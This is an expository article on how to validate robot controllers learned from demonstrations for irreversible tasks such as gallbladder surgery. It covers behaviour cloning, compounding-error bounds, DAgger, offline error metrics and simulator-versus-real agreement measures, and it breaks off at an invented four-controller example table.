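# Validating controllers learned from demonstrations for physical tasks that cannot be restarted

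## Learned controllers and tasks that happen only once

Imitation learning programs a robot by example. Sensors record what experts see and how they move while performing a task, and a computer then uses the recordings to fit a program that produces similar movements in similar situations. Roboticists call this program a controller or a policy. The usual way to test a controller is to run it many times and count the failures. This is difficult when the task includes an irreversible action, such as cutting a duct inside a patient. It is also difficult in emergency response, because the same emergency will not happen again.

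Learned controllers had operated on live animals by late 2026. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) report that a learned controller removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, with a surgeon telling it which phase of the operation came next. Hospital robots do much less on their own. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that 86% of the 49 surgical robots the US regulator cleared between 2015 and 2023 only assist the surgeon, and it found no device in clinical use at either of the two highest levels of autonomy.

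### From demonstrations to a controller

A demonstration is a recording of an expert performing the task once. It pairs observations, usually camera images, with the movement the expert made at each instant. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 160 demonstrations of one small task that a surgical assistant performs at every stitch, which is to grab, pull and release the thread. A person steered a robot arm through the motion each time. The demonstrations contain 32,374 frames in total, or about 200 each.

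Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to turn such recordings into a controller. It is ordinary supervised learning, the procedure that trains a network to label photographs, except that the label on each image is the expert's action. Write $o_i$ for a recorded observation, $a_i$ for the action the expert took there, and $\pi_\theta$ for a controller with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Given $N$ recorded pairs, training looks for the $\theta$ that makes

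$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where $\ell$ measures how far the controller's action lies from the expert's. Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, trained a robot assistant to hold bowel out of a surgeon's way, and for the instrument's movements their $\ell$ is just the absolute difference between the predicted and the recorded motion, added up over a short run of future steps. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the operation went well. The expert's success gets in only through the choice of what to record.

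A rollout is one complete run in which the controller acts. The next image during a rollout depends on what the controller just did, whereas in behaviour cloning it comes from the recording, whatever the controller would have done. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) treat this dependence as the defining feature of imitation learning, which they describe as supervised learning in which the program's outputs change its future inputs. They add that a user presumably wants events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. This goal concerns rollouts, which the formula above does not include.

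### The duct and the cut

Gallbladder removal is the running example. The gallbladder sits under the liver and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove it, a surgeon must seal and cut the cystic duct and the artery beside it. Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University whose group trained a controller for this part of the operation, described it in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) as placing three plastic clips on the artery and three on the duct, then cutting between the clips.

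*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this controller completed the task without human help on all eight pig gallbladders tried, which had already been removed from the animals. Videos on the project page (*SRT-H*, 2025) show the grasper missing the gallbladder, the clip applier overshooting, and the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once. In each video the controller detects the error, backs off and tries again, which it can do because the tissue is still more or less unchanged.

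According to *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety*, most bile duct injuries during gallbladder removal happen because the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it. A patient with a major injury may need several further procedures and a complex reconstruction, may suffer repeated bile duct infections, and may die sooner. The meta-analysis *Intraoperative Variations of Cystic Artery and Duct in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives reported injury rates of 0.3% to 0.7% for the keyhole operation and attributes more than 90% of the injuries to misidentified anatomy. To prevent such errors, surgeons use a routine called the critical view of safety, in which they expose the area until they can conclusively identify the cystic duct and artery before cutting either. When the anatomy stays unclear, the accepted course, described in *The difficult laparoscopic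 cholecystectomy*, is to recognise that conditions have become too hazardous and finish with a safer "bailout" procedure.

So a cut can be skillfully executed and still be disastrous, because the error comes earlier, in deciding which tube is which. A test of how steadily the instruments move would miss that error.

Here, an irreversible step is an action whose harm nobody can repair within the time and means available. A robot holding a clip applier and scissors cannot repair a divided bile duct on the spot, though a specialist may well be able to rebuild it in a later operation. Whether a step is irreversible therefore depends partly on who is standing by and what equipment they have. A torn vessel may be repairable in an operating theatre but fatal at a roadside.

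### What restarts are for

A restart returns a task to an earlier state so that someone can try it again. Robotics uses restarts for both learning and testing, and a task can rule them out for one purpose while still largely allowing them for the other.

A controller trained only on flawless demonstrations has no example of what to do after a mistake. Kim and colleagues addressed this by having the people collecting data place the robot in failure states, with a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then demonstrate how to recover and complete the task. Krieger told Science Friday that anticipating the robot's small mistakes and adding them to the training data by hand was probably the most complex part of the work. Setting up a missed grasp takes a minute and leaves the specimen intact, but a cut through the wrong duct cannot be undone, so there is no recovery to demonstrate.

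Teams can still rehearse the steps that lead up to an irreversible action. In the rabbit experiments of Yee and colleagues, surgeons repeatedly approached the appendix and mimed the cut, pressing the pedal of the electrosurgical tool with the current off, before dividing the appendix once in each animal. The training set held 849 demonstrations from four rabbits, so at most four of them contain a real division. The controller therefore had almost no examples of how living tissue behaves as it is cut, though it had many of the approach.

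For a tester, a restart means repeating a trial under the same conditions. Mazza and colleagues started their controllers from a fixed set of 20 instrument positions, each paired with a place to grasp on an artificial bowel. When one controller scores 17 out of 20 and another scores 10, easier starting positions are unlikely to explain the difference. The artificial bowel returns to its original position after every trial, but once a duct has been cut through, the next controller, or the surgeon providing the comparison, needs another duct.

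In *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, Kim and colleagues made the task repeatable by removing its irreversible step. To compare their controller with an expert surgeon, they altered the robot's instruments to go through the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, which left the tissue intact for the surgeon. The robot moved more smoothly than the surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. The comparison could not assess the quality of the cuts, because the robot made none.

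Neither learning nor testing can be restarted on an actual patient. Most of the learning, though, can happen with restarts on artificial organs, cadavers and simulators before any patient is involved. Mazza and colleagues list the inability to repeat procedures merely to collect data among the reasons surgical demonstrations are scarce, so learning depends heavily on these substitutes. The lack of restarts mainly limits testing, because no patient can have the same duct divided twice, once by the controller and once by a surgeon, to see which did better.

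Emergencies are harder for both the tester and the learner. Crews can drill in a mock-up of a collapsed building, but a real collapse has its own layout and time limits. The tester cannot repeat the trial or run it on a set of similar cases. The learner can still train on drills, but there is less reason to think that they resemble the event.

Two substitutes partly make up for being unable to restart a task. One is a fresh specimen, which allows another attempt under somewhat different conditions. Krieger's group bought cadavers from butchers and found that the anatomy varied even between healthy pigs. This variation is useful because success on eight different gallbladders is better evidence about a ninth than eight successes on one. But two controllers can't be tested on the same duct, and after a failure nobody can restore the tissue to see what would have happened if the grasp had landed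 two millimetres to the left.

The other substitute is a simulated restart, in which the tester starts a simulator from a recorded or invented state as often as needed. The tester can then repeat the task exactly, though only in a model. Even the cut can be repeated, because the simulated duct can be made whole again, and the tester can shift the grasp by two millimetres while leaving everything else unchanged.

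### What the theory assumed

Cohen and colleagues reviewed the formal work on imitation learning up to 2022 and found that all of it concerned repeated episodes of finite length. Each action affects what comes next within an episode, but every episode starts independently of the others, from the same distribution. They give the example of a program that learns to drive. The existing guarantees can apply if it gets a new car after every crash, because its environment then restarts, but not if it has only one car. The experiments they reviewed also relied on an environment that restarts, including those in which the learner asked for help when it was likely to go wrong.

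For a hospital, each operation is a new episode, so a guarantee about the average over many operations would be meaningful. It still wouldn't justify letting a controller learn by failing, because each failure would harm a patient. An emergency service that faces a certain kind of disaster once a decade hardly has a sequence of similar episodes to average over.

Cohen and colleagues accept that if someone can simulate a non-restarting environment accurately, training in the simulator with existing methods could prepare a controller for the real environment. They doubt that this works in general. Their example is a sales representative who deals with clients by email, where nobody can restart a damaged relationship and no simulation would anticipate everything that clients might want. Soft tissue is surely easier to model than a client, but Yee and colleagues describe the transfer of controllers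 from simulation to real deformable tissue as still unreliable. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a learner that never stops learning and passes the decision to the demonstrator when its models of the demonstrator disagree.

All the evidence that is easy to collect comes from settings where restarts are possible: recordings, simulators, artificial organs and specimens from butchers. Anyone who has to approve a controller must therefore decide how much of this evidence, and what kind, is enough to let the controller act where a restart is impossible.

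### Training, ranking and validating

Rollouts are used to train, rank and validate controllers, and readers can easily mistake evidence gathered for one purpose for evidence for another. Training changes a controller, while ranking orders several controllers so that a team can pick one. Validating shows that a particular controller is fit for a stated use. That statement has to cover the task, the kind of patient or site, the equipment, who is supervising, and how often the controller may fail.

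Most published comparisons are rankings. Wang and colleagues trained 28 models using four imitation-learning methods and tested them in 32 configurations. The strongest method then worked alongside a surgeon in a live suturing trial and completed 92% of the stitches. That rate may well be good enough for an assistant that pulls thread, since a surgeon can pick up a dropped thread and carry on. But a controller that divided the wrong duct in 8% of operations would injure patients at more than ten times the rate reported for human surgeons. Ranking four controllers doesn't establish which of them, if any, are good enough for a particular job.

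The rabbit study shows how much ranking controllers can differ from validating them. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator, with 16 runs for each, and tested only the winner on the physical robot. They did not fit the simulated organs' stiffness to the specimen, and they prudently used the simulator only to compare designs. In 3 of its 16 simulated runs, the winning design forced an instrument more than 10 mm off the trocar, the tube through which it enters the abdomen. On the physical robot, working on a rabbit cadaver, the same controller ran for 15 sessions with no violations, and its largest error was 0.23 mm. The simulation therefore looks like a poor predictor of the real violation rate, at least on this one comparison.

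The simulator may still have ranked the designs correctly, since being too harsh on every candidate doesn't necessarily change their order. This study can't settle that, because the other 30 designs never ran on the physical robot. The team then retrained the winning design from scratch on recordings from live rabbits before letting it operate, so the controller that cut living tissue had never run in the simulator. The 31 rounds of simulated trials had selected its design, but evidence about the controller itself had to come from elsewhere.

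## What recorded demonstrations can and cannot show

The easiest way to get evidence about a controller is to test it on recordings the team already has. Before training, the team sets aside a few demonstrations. After training, a program feeds the controller the images from these held-out recordings and compares each action it outputs with the expert's action at that moment. The average difference is the offline error. A computer can calculate this in minutes, without moving a robot.

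### Computing the offline error

For *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) recorded 225 demonstrations of a small robot arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. Cowling kept 25 out of training, drawn from all nine recording batches because the lighting varied a little between them. Whole demonstrations have to be held out because neighbouring frames of one recording are almost identical, so a controller trained on some frames could score well on the others from memory.

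Many current controllers predict a short run of future actions at once, which roboticists call a chunk. The score therefore averages over $N$ frames, the $H$ steps of each chunk that the robot would execute, and the arm's $J$ joints:

$$\text{offline error}=\frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|\hat a_{n,h,j}-a_{n,h,j}\right|$$

where $\hat a$ is the predicted action and $a$ the demonstrated one. Predictions get worse further into the future, so a controller scored over 100 steps will tend to look worse than one scored over 24, even if it is just as good.

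Many papers report a different number, the validation loss, which is the training objective computed on held-out recordings. For some controllers the two are nearly the same. A diffusion policy is a controller that generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, and its loss measures how well the network repairs deliberately corrupted demonstrations. Cowling found that in controllers of this general kind, the validation loss rose two- to five-fold during training while the error of the actions they produced fell by up to 29%. A reader who saw only the validation loss could wrongly conclude that the policy was getting worse.

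Cowling's offline error, measured on 13,372 frames, is precise to within a few percent, whereas ten runs on the real arm leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way. But those frames only show situations that a human expert got into.

### How small errors compound

A controller that drifts slightly off the expert's path sees slightly unfamiliar images, acts a little worse on them, and drifts further. This is compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the controller picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the controller's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

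$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon .$$

The square arises because the controller has $T$ opportunities to make its first mistake, each with probability of about $\epsilon$, and that mistake can affect up to $T$ steps. In the worst case, it takes the controller somewhere no demonstration covered, and the controller does everything wrong for the rest of the run. If the controller always stayed in situations the expert encountered, the extra cost would be only $T\epsilon$.

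Take a controller that deviates with probability 0.1% per step, on a task of 500 steps, which is 50 seconds at ten decisions a second. If deviations are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 0.39 .$$

On a 500-step task, a controller that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time leaves the expert's path in about two runs out of five. The average number of deviations per run, $T\epsilon$, is 0.5. The guarantee limits the extra cost only to $T^2\epsilon$, which is 250 out of a possible 500. Most real controllers do much better than this, but nobody can improve the bound without assuming more, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length.

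*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models a milder possibility, in which each error raises the robot's error rate by a fixed amount. If the rate starts at 0.1% and each error adds one percentage point (numbers chosen here for illustration), the first error takes 1,000 steps on average, the second another 91, and the third another 48.

Even without drift, a controller can have a low average error rate and still make a serious mistake, because the average gives every step the same weight. A controller that copies the surgeon perfectly on 499 steps and cuts the wrong duct on the remaining one has an error rate of 0.2%.

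### DAgger

The obvious remedy is to show the controller what to do in the situations it gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a controller on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run it, and record the situations it reaches.
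3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Add the labelled situations to the training data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

If the resulting controller has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon ,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back on track within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ can also be as large as $T$, and then the guarantee is no better than the old one.

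An irreversible step is close to that worst case. An expert who takes over after a missed grasp can recover in a few seconds, so $u$ is small. After a cut through the common bile duct, having an expert take over makes little difference, so $u$ is large. DAgger's better guarantee therefore applies to the approach, the grasp and the retraction, but offers little assurance about the cut.

DAgger also has to run a partly trained controller on the task, because the algorithm needs data from the mistakes the controller makes there. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash only means restarting. Their guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with the length of the task. The expert can take the controls for part of each early run, which reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. In surgery, DAgger can therefore be used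 only on artificial organs, specimens and simulators.

### Newer bounds, better and worse

For years the $T^2$ bound was the main theoretical argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the situation can be a good deal better. They trained with the log loss, which penalises a controller according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. They also assumed a consistent expert, one network that serves every step, and a set of candidate controllers that includes an exact match for the expert. With $n$ demonstrations, a set $\Pi$ of candidates and a total reward between 0 and $R$, the controller's expected shortfall is then at most of order

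$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The task's length now matters only through $R$. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, but if all that counts is whether the duct is intact at the end, $R$ is 1 and the shortfall doesn't grow with length. Interactive training cannot improve on this without further assumptions.

The result depends on reproducing the expert's exact actions with high probability. That is feasible when the controller chooses from a list of moves, as in a board game or a video game. But a robot joint takes a value from a continuous range, and a controller will practically never output exactly the expert's value. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue that such guarantees cannot be obtained for these robots, and they prove a much worse result for simple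 controllers.

Their theorem concerns strongly stable systems, which settle back exponentially quickly after a disturbance, both by themselves and with the expert in control. Even for these systems, where one would expect imitation to be easy, they construct tasks in which any smooth, deterministic controller learned only from demonstrations makes errors that exceed its error on the expert's own situations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps, so a tenth of a millimetre becomes 13 mm.

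The proof uses two hypothetical machines, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections steady that expert's machine but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't show which machine the controller will run. A controller that did nothing would be safe on both, since each machine settles without help, but its error on the demonstrations would be large. To match the demonstrations, the controller has to make corrections, and because it is smooth, it makes similar corrections in nearby situations that the expert never visited. Whatever it does there, its small errors grow on one of the two machines. A learner that knew how its machine responds could avoid this failure, at least in principle.

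Several things escape the theorem:

- **Action chunking.** The controller commits to several actions before it looks again, so its action no longer depends only on the present situation.
- **Diffusion policies.** Their randomness varies with the situation in a way that the theorem's simple controllers don't allow.
- **Spread-out demonstrations.** If the experts' recordings cover the neighbourhood of the usual path densely enough, even plain behaviour cloning keeps the errors small. This holds even for machines that would be unstable on their own, as long as the expert keeps them steady.

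Simchowitz and colleagues compared several methods on one of their constructed systems. Plain behaviour cloning went badly off course, a diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight did better still. Sending no commands at all eventually beat every learned controller, which suggests how difficult the constructed system is. They also prove that when the system itself may be unstable, there are tasks on which no method can avoid exponential growth in error if it learns only from expert recordings.

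It is unclear how much of this applies to surgery. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and found that error did not grow with task length, so the problem does not arise in every task. The controller that operated on the rabbits was a diffusion policy that used action chunks, so the theorem proving failure in stable systems does not cover it, but that does not prove it will succeed. Tissue that springs back when the grasper lets go is probably stable in roughly the sense the theorem requires, though tissue that has started to tear under tension probably isn't.

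### Reweighting old runs

Since the offline error looks only at single actions, a natural next thought is to estimate the outcome of a whole run from recordings of someone else's runs. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. The standard version gives each recorded run a weight

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_E(a_t\mid o_t)},$$

which is the probability that the new controller $\pi$ would have taken the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the expert $\pi_E$ would. Runs that resemble the new controller's behaviour count for more. The weighted average of the recorded outcomes then estimates how the new controller would do.

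The method works only if the expert has, at least occasionally, done everything the controller might do. If the controller sometimes grips the duct in a place no surgeon would, there is no recorded run to weight, and the estimate leaves out what happens next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) expresses a similar condition through a number $C$, the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the controller visits a situation to how often the expert does. The paper's approach can correct for the difference as long as $C$ is finite, using a simulator along with the recordings. If the controller reaches a situation the expert never visited, $C$ is infinite and the correction fails.

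Even when the expert covers everything, the weights become useless on long tasks. Suppose that at each step the expert chooses between two equally good moves by the toss of a coin, and the controller picks one of them 72% of the time. This is a harmless difference in taste. It multiplies the average squared weight by about 1.2 per step, though, and after 50 steps

$$1.2^{50}\approx 9{,}100 .$$

A few runs then have nearly all the weight, and it takes roughly 9,100 recorded runs to give as much information as one direct trial. The 849 demonstrations in the rabbit study would be worth about a tenth of a trial. At 500 steps, the number of recorded runs needed to match one direct trial has 40 digits.

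Demonstrations are also poorly suited to evaluating a controller because nearly all of them succeed. If every recorded operation succeeded, any weighted average of the outcomes is a 100% success rate, regardless of the controller.

Other offline estimators can do better with richer data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one, SoftOPC, whose scores for 15 models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' real success rates. However, SoftOPC evaluates models that assign a value to each possible action, and a behaviour-cloned controller doesn't produce these values.

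### What experts don't record

Bile duct injuries are rare in recordings of gallbladder removals, and anyone assembling examples for a robot to copy would remove them. Near misses are even harder to find, because a surgeon who reaches for the wrong tube and then changes course shows only a slight hesitation on the video. Recoveries appear mainly in staged recordings. The recordings held out for testing come from the same collection and have the same gaps, so they can't show what the controller does in the missing situations.

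The most common failure of Cowling's ball-picking arm was that it never moved. One group of diffusion policies sat still in 96% of their runs, and a pretrained controller called SmolVLA did so in 47%. In the demonstrations the person always started moving eventually, so no recording showed an arm stuck at rest. But many recordings began with a short pause while the person got ready, and on those frames holding still was the correct answer. The habit that ruined the runs therefore lowered the offline error. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success for the diffusion policies went from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, and their offline error got slightly worse.

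Self-driving cars have had the same problem. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a controller can predict the driver's actions by repeating the previous one. This shortcut looks excellent on recordings, where the previous action was a human's and therefore sensible, but Spencer and colleagues describe how a car that relies on it keeps braking after braking once by mistake. To avoid a surgical version of this problem, the rabbit team left the instrument's jaw opening out of the controller's input. A controller that received it had learned to keep closing the jaw whenever it was already closing.

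Recorded demonstrations also don't show how an object will move when the controller touches it. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to pull a network cable out of one socket and plug it into another. None of the offline measures they tried could predict how often the hand would pick up the connector. They suspect that grasps fail at first contact, when the connector shifts under the robot's fingers. A replayed recording shows only how it shifted under the demonstrator's. One controller's success rate rose from 50% to 80% after they added recordings of people correcting a misaligned connector, but there were so few trials that the increase could be chance.

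### How well offline error has predicted success

Offline error is a poor way to choose a controller. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), usually called robomimic after its software, tested every saved version of its controllers in simulation. The version with the lowest validation loss, or the last one saved, performed between 10% and 100% worse than the best version, where 100% worse means it never succeeded.

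Measurements from 2026 are more detailed, and they don't all agree. Ideally, the correlations below between error and success would be near −1, meaning that lower error goes with higher success.

The most favourable results come from simulation. *WorldToken* (2026) reports that across 50 simulated controllers, lower error generally went with higher success. The agreement was looser for single tasks. In 230 task-by-task comparisons, the error improved every time, while success could go up or down. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, found a rank correlation of −0.61 between error and success across 27 simulated controllers, but the controller with the lowest error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the most successful one. Among five controllers that differed only in how much data they had trained on, the correlation was +0.90, meaning that higher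 error tended to go with higher success.

Huang and colleagues also found a partial solution. Most of a demonstration consists of moving through free space, where many paths are equally good and a large difference from the expert's path doesn't indicate a worse controller. They had an AI model watch each video and mark the short intervals in which accuracy matters, such as a grasp or an insertion. They then computed the error on those intervals only, after smoothing the controller's output as the robot would and allowing for small differences in timing. The correlation improved to −0.87, and the measure correctly identified the best controller. But it was unreliable on two real tasks where different groups of people, with different styles, had recorded the training and test data. In one case the correlation was +0.40. This matters for surgery because surgeons trained in different hospitals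 may well do the same step differently.

Results on real robots are worse. Abbas and colleagues evaluated 281 controllers in about 1,700 trials and computed 67 offline measures. Only five of these were reliable, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80, and only among 21 versions of a single design. All five describe how short and smooth the predicted motion is, so they amount to one measure. For the same 21 versions, validation loss had almost no correlation with successful insertion (+0.08).

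Cowling compared offline error with success in 930 real runs. Within each design, lower error correlated with higher success, with coefficients from −0.23 to −0.88. But more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success, and the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among controllers trained on the same recordings, offline error did not predict success. Four copies of SmolVLA, identical except for the random numbers used in training, had errors within about 1% of each other, but on the robot they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs. Across designs, the ranking by error was the reverse of the ranking by success, and the design with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs.

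Part of that reversal comes from scoring the designs over different numbers of future steps, but SmolVLA and another pretrained controller, π0.5, were both scored over 50. Their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, yet they succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs. Nearly all of the difference came from SmolVLA failing to start moving the arm. Once the arm was moving, the two succeeded about equally often, and SmolVLA's offline error predicted its success well, with a correlation of −0.81.

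This last result probably explains much of the disagreement. Offline error works reasonably well for comparing versions of one design when the task is short and the recordings cover the situations involved. It is unreliable when controllers fail in ways the recordings don't contain, and those are the failures a safety assessor is looking for. In the rabbit study, offline error fell as simulated safety violations rose. All of this evidence concerns ranking controllers, and none of these studies establishes an offline error low enough to certify one for any use.

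### What the recordings are good for

Recordings are still useful for narrower checks. Offline error can show when further training has stopped helping, and a very unusual value often means that something broke in the training run. For safety, checks on particular events are more valuable.

Before the live operations, Yee and colleagues checked the retrained controller against limits they had fixed in advance, having given up on choosing controllers by average error. They used the last 5% of their recordings, which the controller had not seen. It had to close the jaws whenever the surgeon did, at nearly the same moment. Its rate of false activations of the electrosurgical tool was 0.019, against a limit of 0.05, and its rate of missed activations was 0.032, against a limit of 0.30. The looser limit for misses is sensible because a missed activation usually causes a delay, while a false one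 can burn the wrong tissue.

A test like this can give strong grounds for rejecting a controller. If the controller calls for current too early on a recording of a surgeon's well-executed approach, it should not be used on patients. Passing is weaker evidence, because during an operation the controller's input will depend on its own approach rather than the surgeon's. A gallbladder team could run a similar check on the error that causes most injuries. Surgeons would label the ducts in held-out videos, including some of unusual anatomy, and the team would count how often the controller aims its clips at the wrong duct or calls for a cut before the anatomy is clear.

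Teams can also build offline tests for situations that ordinary scoring overlooks. Cowling proposes showing each controller the opening frames of a recording, with the arm still at rest, and measuring whether its output would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this test predicts which controllers get stuck. Teams also can't write a test for a failure they haven't thought of, and Cowling thought of this one after watching hundreds of runs in which the arm didn't move.

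Finally, recordings can show where the controller has had no examples. Cowling mapped the position of every ball from the camera images. With 12 training demonstrations, 9 of the 25 held-out balls lay outside the area spanned by the training balls, and a typical held-out ball was 19 mm from the nearest training ball. With 200 demonstrations, the typical distance was 5 mm. Of the ten test positions, the two with the lowest success rates were also the two furthest from any ball in the smallest training set, but ten positions are too few to prove that distance was the cause.

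A surgical map would need many more dimensions, such as inflammation, bleeding, scarring, the course of the ducts and the make of the endoscope, and it is easy to leave one out. Cowling's map covered position but not brightness, and the room was dimmer during the tests than during the recordings. Under brighter light, the diffusion policies that had started in 2 of 50 runs started in 16. Software can compare the scene with the recordings during an operation and flag it if it is unfamiliar, but someone must still choose the right things to compare.

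## Running the controller from simulated restarts

Unlike a recording, a simulator responds to the controller. After each command, it computes what the cameras would show next and returns that image. This can reveal failures that offline error misses, such as drift or an arm that never starts moving. It is hard to know how closely simulated runs match real ones, but several groups have measured this by running the same controllers in simulation and in reality.

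### One simulated run

Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, tested controllers for the da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the da Vinci surgical robot that researchers can program. Their procedure is typical:

1. Run the controller on the real robot, and save the first camera image of each run.
2. Give that image to the controller, which returns a series of movements.
3. Give the image and the first 12 movements to the simulator, which generates the next 12 video frames, or 1.2 seconds.
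4. Give the last of those frames to the controller, and continue in this way until the time limit.
5. Score the finished video as a success or a failure.
6. Repeat from every saved image, several times each, because the generated video varies with a random seed.

The real runs in step 1 are for checking the simulator. A team that already trusts its simulator can take starting images from any recording, or reconstruct a scene in 3D and rearrange it.

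Some simulators store the position of every object, so a short program can test whether the needle is between the jaws. A generated video contains only pixels, so the outcome has to be judged from the images. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to score robot runs, points out that the judge must decide both whether the task succeeded and whether the video is faithful to what the robot would really have done. Zbinden and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,310 short clips to recognise both successes and physical anomalies, such as a gripper passing through an object. If an anomaly comes before the success, the run counts as a failure. The classifier agreed with human raters about as well as two raters agreed with each other (0.84 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The strict rule is sensible, but it means that some recorded failures come from errors in the simulator, not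 the controller.

### Physics simulators and world models

A physics simulator uses properties specified by its builders, such as each organ's shape, stiffness and attachments, to calculate how things move. Oh, Yee and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints*, describe a simulator from the group behind the rabbit operations. They filmed a specimen with a depth camera and modelled six of its organs as a mesh of 43,956 small tetrahedra. The camera recorded only the front of each organ, so they assumed a rounded back. It also couldn't show the membranes that tether the bowel, so they pinned about 42% of the mesh's points in place. They took the stiffness values from the literature rather than from the specimen.

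Soft tissue is hard to grip in such a model. With friction alone, the simulated jaws failed to hold the appendix in all 15 attempts, so the team made tissue stick to the jaws as soon as they close on it. This worked in 13 of 15 attempts, and the calculation failed in the other two. Tissue that sticks can't slip, so the simulator can show when a grasp misses but not when it is too weak. For the cut, the program only checks that the blades closed on the tissue. The organ stays in one piece, so the simulator can't show what happens after this irreversible step.

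Oh and colleagues also re-enacted five real lifts in the simulator and compared how far marked points on the tissue moved. The simulator's typical error was 11.8 mm, not much better than the 14.2 mm error from predicting that the tissue wouldn't move at all. They don't claim that the simulator is biologically realistic, and they offer it for screening controllers.

A world model is a neural network trained on video and the robot's recorded movements to predict what the cameras would show next, so nobody has to specify any stiffness. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, 2026) lists bleeding, smoke from electrosurgery and wet, shiny surfaces among the effects that physics simulators handle badly. A world model can learn what these look like from recordings, but it learns only their appearance. Nothing in the network requires blood to come from a vessel or a thread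 to keep its length. It also learns only from recorded events, which seldom include a torn artery. Neither of the two NVIDIA studies compares simulated bleeding with real bleeding, because suture pads contain no blood and organs from dead animals have no circulation.

Thread is hard to simulate accurately with either a physics simulator or a world model. Physics simulators often approximate a rope or thread as a chain of short rigid links, which bends and slides differently from the real thing. World models tend to blur thin objects. Zbinden and colleagues report that the edges of needles, thread and grippers were sometimes so uncertain that raters struggled to tell success from failure. In the model of Gamazo Tejero and colleagues, a thread that crosses over itself can change shape, which is a problem when the task is to tie a knot.

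### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a team runs $N$ controllers both in simulation and on the real robot. Let $S_i$ be the success rate of controller $i$ in simulation and $R_i$ its success rate on the robot. Researchers usually report three numbers.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

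where the bars denote averages. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when two controllers rank differently in simulation than in reality, and 0 otherwise. For each controller, the formula takes the largest real difference in success between it and any controller it is misranked against, then averages these values over all controllers. The average is 0 when the simulated ranking matches the real one.

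Simulation bias is the average overstatement:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-R_i)$$

Here is an invented example with four controllers.

| Controller | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 80% |
| D | 80% | 90% |

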